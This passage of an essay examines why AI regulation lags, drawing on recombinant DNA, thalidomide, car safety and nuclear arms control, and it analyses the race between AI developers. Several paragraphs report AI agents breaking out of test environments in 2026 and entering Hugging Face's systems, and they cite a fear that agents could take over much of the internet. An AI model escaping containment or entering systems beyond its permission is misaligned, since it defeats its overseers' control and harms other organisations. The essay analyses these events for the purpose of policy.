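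The old law works less well when any of these conditions is missing. Money can't undo a death. A company can't compensate the victims of a disaster whose cost exceeds everything it owns, and for the same reason, the threat of damages won't make it careful enough about causing one. Some injuries are spread so thinly that nobody has a good reason to sue. People may also be unable to prove that AI caused their loss, for example if a system they never knew about rejected their job application.

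It can also be hard to hold the right people responsible when an automated system causes harm. After an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, investigators found that Uber's engineers had switched off some of the car's safety features. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors charged the person Uber had hired to sit behind the wheel. Calo sees this as typical, because courts look for a human to blame and usually find one who did not design the system. He also imagines a hybrid car that learns to save energy by running its engine overnight to charge its battery. The car is in a closed garage, and its exhaust poisons the family upstairs. If the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen this, American courts would be reluctant to find them at fault, and no one would have the guilty mind needed for criminal punishment.

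The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 raise the same difficulty. If an OpenAI employee had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, the old hacking law would have applied. That law is much harder to apply when a model breaks in during a test and no one at the company intended it. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, but only after the breach.

Regulators can sometimes use existing law before damage happens. Italy's data protection authority, for instance, could issue its order against ChatGPT without waiting for anyone to sue. So the age of a law matters less than whether it gives an official the power to step in early. American law gives no official that power over most dangerous abilities of frontier models. The critics are right that this gap is a choice.

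### Who gains from calling AI unprecedented

Many critics suspect that companies exaggerate how new and fast AI is because doing so suits them. Calo says the people selling AI have an enormous profit motive for persuading American policymakers that it is too complicated and moves too quickly to regulate, and that they have succeeded. James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025 that talk of coming superintelligence gives authority to the people building it and draws attention away from harm AI already does. In September 2026, the British think tank Chatham House also raised the question of who benefits, in *Is AI really getting out of control?*

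In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objects to reports that described the Hugging Face incident as a "breakout" by "rogue" agents. Such words make software sound as if it had a will of its own, and Sinha argues that they misdirect public concern and derail policy. The warning is fair, since a reader who pictures agents escaping may forget to ask who built the system meant to contain them. But however the incident is described, the models did get into another company's systems.

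David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a nearly opposite accusation when Amodei proposed new rules for frontier AI companies in November 2026. He called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford tests and lawyers whose cost would ruin a small competitor, so a demanding law may protect them.

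These suspicions are reasonable, and they could all be true of different companies. But Calo thinks the industry stresses AI's speed to avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks a leading company wants regulation for its own benefit. If the same claim about speed can serve both purposes, its usefulness to the speaker is little evidence of whether it is true. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests of his own, but they don't make him wrong about Amodei's plan.

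A speaker's interest should affect how far we rely on their word, most of all where outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the material that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research. It matters much less for the dates of laws, which anyone can look up. People with no AI to sell have reached similar conclusions. Ogburn and Marchant described the lag years before ChatGPT, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds it in AI. Others have given up an interest before speaking out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation is good evidence that he believes this, but not that he is right.

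### Flexible rules instead of new agencies

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who generally opposes heavy regulation, also thinks the lag is real. In a 2018 essay on the Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog, he gives it three causes. Inventors combine existing technologies, such as sensors and cheap computing, so each advance makes others easier. The public quickly gets used to new products and resists losing them. And old rules and temporary fixes have built up in American government and slow it down. His example of the lag is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft, which began in the late 1990s and continued while rival web browsers appeared without its help.

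In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), Thierer cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte that found 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. These figures don't show how many of the rules needed updating. General wording has kept fair use workable through the arrival of photocopiers, video recorders and search engines. A rule that sets a number, such as a limit on computing power, goes out of date much sooner.

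Thierer's remedy is soft law: technical standards, codes of conduct, official guidance, and "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under relaxed rules. These are quick to change, and courts can still punish fraud or award damages for harm. He would rather improve existing bodies than wait for new ones. Congress, for instance, abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the mid-1990s and is unlikely to revive it, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a team that does similar work.

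Most of this list resembles what governments had already tried with AI. Doezema and Frahm quote the research group Algorithm Watch, which complained in 2019 that companies take part in ethical debates to postpone binding laws. Although soft law is easy to update, companies can ignore it just as easily. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, still needs companies' agreement to test their models.

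Thierer has also been inconsistent about governing technologies early. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he dismissed "upstream governance", or shaping a technology before it spreads, as a polite name for the precautionary principle, which holds that innovators should prove their products safe first. Four years later, he listed the upstream governance movement among the supporters of flexible governance.

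Thierer makes a large exception for some technologies whose harm is highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He accepts that these call for immediate formal regulation, and perhaps prohibition, and he says existential risks need more urgent attention than other concerns. His approach is probably quicker and cheaper than a new agency for dealing with chatbots that give bad legal advice, but his exception points towards binding rules for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. How far his argument applies to frontier AI therefore depends on how dangerous the models are.

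## Why regulators act late: genetic engineering, medicines and cars

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can prevent a technology's harms only if they know what those harms are or will be and can still change the technology. While the technology is easy to change, they usually know too little to see why they should change it.

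### Ignorance early, rigidity late

Collingridge's main illustration was the car. Engineers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. By the time the damage was obvious, control had become, in Collingridge's words, "costly and slow". He attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies develop around a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. Companies and workers who depend on the technology for income also have reason to resist.

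Regulators' ignorance of a technology's harms doesn't lessen with time unless someone independent studies them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings determined the accepted limit for safe exposure, which was wrong. Kehoe was also medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for petrol.

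Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. He distrusted technologies that come in large units, take years to build and need specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition makes correction harder, because rivals all try to improve the same design and stop exploring others.

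Thierer, writing on the Technology Liberation Front, reads the dilemma as an implicit argument for controlling new technologies before they spread. Collingridge's own remedy is more permissive. It lets a society go ahead with a technology without proof of safety, as long as the society can still back out. Even so, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) warn in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* that anyone who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

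Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. But Croy points out that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than their grandparents could forecast those of a petrol car. He concludes that developers should always keep some easily corrected options open, and pay for more as the dangers become predictable.

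The law professor Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a factory uses a completely new process but emits gases that chemists understand. He finds that regulators have struggled more when the harm happened in a way scientists had not known about, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Recombinant DNA, where the rules came before any known harm

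Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. Bacteria that carry it can copy a gene or make the gene's product, such as insulin. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, said at a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg in alarm. Berg at first dismissed Pollack's worries but abandoned the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

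Two years later, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that this raised both the fears and the commercial hopes. In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking others to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. According to *Trust in Science*, one type would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself.

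About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded precautions, so that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria. The weakened bacteria fit what Collingridge would later recommend, because a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory does much less harm if it escapes. The scientists also acted before anyone had a product to sell. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that the techniques had no practical application yet.

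The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines on 23 June 1976, about four years after Berg's group had made the first recombinant molecules. The guidelines took effect that day for the agency's own laboratories and the researchers it funded (NIH, 1976). Companies were free to ignore them, although Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, found that most had decided to follow them. Congress considered several bills that would have bound everyone and passed none. Even researchers covered by the rules sometimes broke them. Yi mentions a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

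NIH could correct its guidelines without going back to Congress. In December 1978, after a long struggle, it finished a revision that relaxed many of them, as Fredrickson, the NIH director, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The risks were still hypothetical several years later, according to Talbot in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

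Parson attributes the early action to conditions that were unusually favourable for control. The researchers were few, knew one another and depended on public grants, so a funding agency could set terms. Those conditions no longer exist. WBHM reported in *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that it is hard to imagine another meeting like Asilomar.

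Asilomar's success is less certain than its reputation suggests. Parson accepts that the scientists may have assessed the risk well, but also that they may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky, and the absence of a disaster is consistent with either.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then ruled biological warfare out of the discussion. One working group had drafted a call for a treaty against genetically altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out of their statement. Berg offered a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA.

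A stronger sentence would probably not have stopped that programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet government had signed it and continued the programme anyway. Still, a meeting that discusses only accidents can leave people thinking that accidents are the only danger.

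The meeting also left out the questions of whether people should alter genes at all and who would profit. The historian Charles Weiner said the focus was on "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Yi adds that Stanford had filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and that Berg knew about it. Cohen and Boyer had both signed the July letter.

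The choice of participants reinforced this narrowness. Berg seems to have picked most of them himself. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a paper but no delegate, and one of its members thought a single dissenter among 150 people would have been a "set-up". Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, argues that Asilomar strengthened the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for controversial technologies (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

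These criticisms are fair, but a broader meeting might have agreed on nothing. Even within the chosen group, James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed both the pause and any declaration. The organisers gave up breadth for speed, and they probably could not have had much of both in four days.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

With medicines, harm came before stricter regulation. In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, without prescription. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked it to missing or shortened limbs in babies, and the company withdrew it within two weeks. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

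The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because of a law passed after an earlier one. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Sales could begin after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found its evidence inadequate, which kept the drug off the market. Reports of nerve damage in adults increased her doubts, and she then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, although nobody had yet connected it to birth defects.

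The company had meanwhile given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, and at least 17 American babies were born with defects as a result. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported how close the country had come to a much larger disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but his bill, which dealt largely with prices, had been losing support. Congress then passed a stronger version of its safety provisions, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

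Congress acted five years after thalidomide first went on sale, but less than eleven months after it was withdrawn. The disaster affected the timing of the law more than its content. The law required proof that a drug worked, which would not have kept thalidomide off the market because it was an effective sedative. Legislators who wanted that requirement already had a bill ready when the public became angry.

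A disaster doesn't always bring a quick law, either. West Germany, where thalidomide did the most damage, did not pass a comparable law until 1976. Strict rules can also do harm, which is much harder to see than injured children because patients who die waiting for a treatment seldom make the news. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the American amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though economists still dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

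### Cars, where people counted the deaths for decades

Cars were killing people in the United States by 1899. Ford introduced the Model T in October 1908, and the country's total road deaths passed a million in the early 1950s. Congress did not give the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars until 9 September 1966, 58 years after the Model T. The first standards took effect in January 1968.

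The states had regulated drivers with speed limits and licences long before governments regulated car designers. Drivers do cause most crashes, so blaming them seemed reasonable, and it suited the manufacturers. The manufacturers also helped to shift blame onto pedestrians. A book review in Resilience describes how American car companies promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and got cities to punish it. Police reports recorded what a driver had done wrong, but seldom whether the steering column had gone through the driver's chest. By the early 1950s, researchers had shown that seat belts and padded interiors could save people in crashes, whoever had caused them. Manufacturers resisted making this equipment compulsory because it cost money and reminded buyers of danger.

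No single disaster comparable to thalidomide led Congress to regulate car safety. In November 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee the following March. Both houses of Congress passed the safety bill that summer with no votes against. The public already knew about road deaths, but could now blame manufacturers as well as drivers.

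Americans suffered about 24 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.2 in 2024. The rate fell by a little over 3 percent a year before 1966 and a little under 3 percent a year afterwards, so these figures alone don't show that the 1966 law sped up the decline. Better roads, medical care and driving habits also helped throughout. But the rate had been rising just before the law, from 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966. The federal safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Many people would therefore have lived if the rules had come twenty years earlier.

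| Technology | First use | Binding US rules | Lag | What set the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | First molecules, 1972 | Guidelines for NIH-funded research, June 1976 | About 4 years | A small expert community that needed public money |
| Thalidomide | First sale, in West Germany, October 1957 | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 5 years | A visible disaster and a bill already in Congress |
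| Cars | Model T, October 1908 | Safety act, September 1966 | 58 years | A habit of blaming drivers, and industry resistance |

By this standard, the EU has not been especially slow with AI. Enforcement comes 44 months after ChatGPT's release, or just over six years after June 2020, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to developers. The dates in every row of the table could be chosen differently, but no reasonable choice would make Europe's response to AI as slow as America's response to cars.

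However, AI changes faster than the car did, which the lag in years doesn't show. Ford sold the Model T until 1927 without changing it fundamentally, so what people learned about the car in 1910 was still useful ten years later. AI companies replace their best models every few months. Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". AI can be both at once, since businesses may already depend on it while nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

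### Anthropic's case for transparency first

Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma in his June 2026 essay to explain why Anthropic did not ask for binding tests sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company already feared that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it did not know which tests and safeguards would work, so he expected detailed rules to miss their target.

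Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. It backed such laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for more precise rules later. Amodei now wants compulsory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would also require companies to protect their models from theft.

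His best evidence that early rules go wrong comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says that when the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, it found that minor items could take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Nevada's first law on driverless cars failed in much the same way.

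But Kelsey's experience with thalidomide counts against waiting. When Congress passed the 1938 law, it was thinking of poisonous ingredients and knew nothing about drugs that deform embryos. The law still worked because it let an official demand evidence and hold a product back until she was satisfied. Amodei's argument is strong against long lists of required precautions but much weaker against a general power like this. In 2023, legislators could have given an agency a similar power over frontier models and let it choose the tests and revise them, as NIH revised its guidelines.

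Anthropic also knew more in 2023 than the word "ignorance" suggests. The dangers it foresaw then, biological weapons and loss of control, are two of the four areas in its present proposal, and its uncertainty was mostly about methods. Years before ChatGPT, Parson listed AI among the technologies whose single name covers so many different risks that it is easy to write a poorly targeted rule. People understand some of those risks better than others. Breaking into computers and spreading disease are old harms with well-known mechanisms, even if AI gives more people the means. Amodei's plea of ignorance is most convincing for the much newer problem of a model that works against its developers.

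An agency with early power to hold back AI models, but few good tests, might have delayed harmless models or approved dangerous ones and reassured the public. Kelsey could ask for animal studies and patient records, but in 2023 nobody had comparable methods for AI. Amodei's position also spared his company from binding tests for several years, though the company now asks for them.

The history of cars raises a different doubt, about whether disclosure leads to action. Americans had national figures for road deaths for half a century before Congress regulated car design, and for much of that time the records directed attention to drivers. Transparency laws for AI will have a similar weakness if companies report only what they already think is important. They work better if outsiders can decide what to ask. Even years of honest reports may change very little unless someone has the power to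 act on them.

### When a society can't learn from the first disaster

Societies could learn from thalidomide and from cars because the harm, though terrible, was limited. Once Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, exposure to it fell quickly. The injuries were so unusual that doctors noticed them. If the drug had slightly increased heart attacks instead, it might have stayed on sale for decades. Car crashes kill a few people at a time, so a country can study one year's deaths and make the next year's cars safer. Parson makes a similar point about pollution, where rules typically lag and then catch up. That counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without suddenly collapsing.

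The scientists who paused their work in 1974 feared releasing a microbe that could spread from person to person and, unlike a batch of pills, could not be recalled. Some of the harms people now fear from AI could not be recalled either, including an engineered pandemic and a system that its developers can no longer shut down. Amodei says that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst outcome may be far worse. It is odd to require the same sort of proof before acting on these dangers as on a faulty medicine, because evidence that a model had helped someone start a pandemic would come too late to be much use.

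Irreversibility doesn't justify every precaution, since people can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost anything. Before physicists switched on new particle colliders, a few experts thought the collisions might conceivably destroy the Earth, and others called this impossible. The physicists assessed the risk and went ahead. Decisions like this need some estimate of probability, which was Croy's objection to Collingridge. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and the disaster it would prevent costs $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by one in ten thousand. No one can measure a chance that small for AI. But as this example shows, legislators don't need to think a catastrophe likely before they require tests, provided the tests reduce the risk.

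People can learn from near misses without waiting for a disaster. Parson credits part of aviation's safety record to careful tracking of failures that killed nobody, and to layers of protection that stop one fault from causing a crash. AI companies had a similar warning in the summer of 2026, when agents broke out of test environments and the companies learned about containment with tolerable harm. Some dangers come without such warnings, though. Someone using a model to design a pathogen may fail several times in private, and the first attempt that outsiders notice could be the one that works.

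How much evidence to require before release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a dangerous model that runs only on its own computers, perhaps within hours. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and thousands of people have downloaded them, it can't withdraw the model, so testing after release can't replace testing before it.

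## Why rivals do not slow down: the lesson of nuclear weapons

A developer may release a model that it knows is dangerous and could hold back, because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Many people at AI companies give this as the reason they can't slow down alone. Governments had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and they took more than twenty years to agree on a treaty to control their spread.

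### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. A's number comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, racing puts A far ahead, which is worth 4, while slowing down too is worth only 3. If B races, racing keeps A level, which is worth 2, while slowing down leaves A behind, which is worth only 1. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

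Now suppose that A and B agree to slow down and can inspect each other. If A cheats, B finds out with probability q and starts racing too, which leaves A with 2. If B doesn't find out, A gets 4. On average, cheating gives A

4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q

Keeping the agreement gives A 3, so A gains by cheating only if q is below one half. The bigger the prize, the more reliable inspection has to be. If getting far ahead were worth 10 instead of 4, B would have to catch A at least seven times in eight to deter cheating. Even perfect inspection doesn't guarantee a slowdown. A still does better by racing if it expects B to race, so the two have to trust each other enough to start slowing down.

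A changed view of the danger can have the same effect as inspection. Suppose both developers decide that whoever gets far ahead may lose control of its own AI, so that winning is worth only 2.5. Neither then wants to race against a rival that is slowing down. But both have to change their minds, because if only A does, B will still race, and A will race to avoid falling behind.

Real races have more than two players, and nobody knows the true values. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about how bad it would be to fall behind.

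### Why international control of the bomb failed in 1946

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms, and physicists soon realised this might make a bomb possible. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing their results. Frédéric Joliot in Paris replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, since American newspapers had already reported some of the work. His group published in April 1939.

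The United States built the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason, but nearly everyone else kept working. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

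Some people proposed controls before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, nearly five years after the warning, and the test still surprised most American intelligence officers.

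The most detailed plan for control was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of experts led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They thought that inspections alone would not be enough. Instead, a United Nations authority would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have them all if the arrangement broke down. In the table's terms, this would have made betrayal less costly to the victim. (Another part of the plan rested on a mistake. The experts believed that they could treat reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is impossible.)

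President Truman's delegate to the UN, the financier Bernard Baruch, changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946, when he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The original report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The Soviet Union would then have revealed its secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the plan.

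Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. Each government asked the other to take the risk of slowing down first.

The UN commission voted for Baruch's plan in December by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 American officials had given up hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviets probably were. Even a fairer plan might well have failed.

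It is still remarkable that the United States officially offered to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics, and scientists who campaigned for control. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

### Which controls came later, and which worked

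Both countries kept building throughout the negotiations. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Britain, France and China tested their own bombs between 1952 and 1964. The UN commission closed in 1952, according to the LessWrong essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and a much weaker body followed in 1957.

| Control | Year | Years after Hiroshima | Result |
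|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | 1 | Failed in the UN |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | 12 | Inspects civilian nuclear material, but missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s |
| Washington-Moscow hotline | 1963 | 18 | Helps leaders avoid misunderstandings and limits no weapons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | Stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the open air, while underground tests continued |
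| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 | Most countries have kept to it, but North Korea left and built a bomb |
| First treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles | 1972 | 27 | Capped launchers, though the number of warheads kept rising |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 42 | Eliminated a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on site, and ended in 2019 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably achieved the most. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb keep their weapons if they promised to negotiate disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire the bomb, accepted IAEA inspections and received help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today nine do. Some of the other countries might never have built one even without the treaty, because bombs are expensive and many countries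 had American or Soviet protection.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The superpowers thus agreed to restrain other countries before they restrained themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau, which would make an AI agreement harder. But the plateau didn't stop the nuclear race. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 weapons.

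Luck also played a part. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A later government review found that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed it was a false alarm.

The absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the controls were good enough. If the chance of such a war had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet Union got the bomb, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 2 percent a year, the chance would still have been 21 percent.

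### What nuclear history can teach people who govern AI

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their references for more. She left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory in depth. The 43 works cover four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, security and strategy between states, international institutions, and safety rules within one country.

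These works list large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, which is hard to see or count. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. People use AI throughout the economy, and it changes quickly. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to make nearly everyone agree about the danger.

Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases aren't very similar. It can provide concepts such as deterrence, evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and examples of mistakes to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord draws one such lesson from the American bomb project, where Soviet spies stole secrets despite very strict security. He thinks AI companies shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI in the hope that secrecy will keep them ahead. Stafford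 and colleagues combine models of arms races and patent races. They find that competition between closely matched rivals is especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems.

Hatz selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so she was likely to find that people can learn from it. Her review describes how scholars use the comparison, but it can't show how often the comparison misleads them.

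Many of these scholars agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon. A country that falls behind in making cars can buy them from abroad. If AI is similar, the payoff for falling behind might be 2.5 instead of 1, and a developer would rather let a reckless rival go ahead than race against it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means and how a small lead on frontier models would turn into military domination.

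The objection is strong for most uses of AI and weaker for a few. A company that gets a better translation program six months late loses some money, but a country whose rival has a much better system for breaking into computers may be in serious trouble within weeks. Companies sell both abilities in the same model, so governments can't easily slow one and leave the other alone. Nuclear power is easier to separate from nuclear weapons than these abilities are from each other, though harder than Oppenheimer's group believed.

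### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The employees wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

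The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask any company to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of ability. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

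*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan that month. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do at some banks. This is the part of the plan that would raise q. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and has since begun working with them. Under the plan, companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some such agreements might be illegal. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

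Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because of the Hugging Face breach. He fears that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally". Unlike Hiroshima, the breach hurt nobody, but it changed how two rivals saw the danger.

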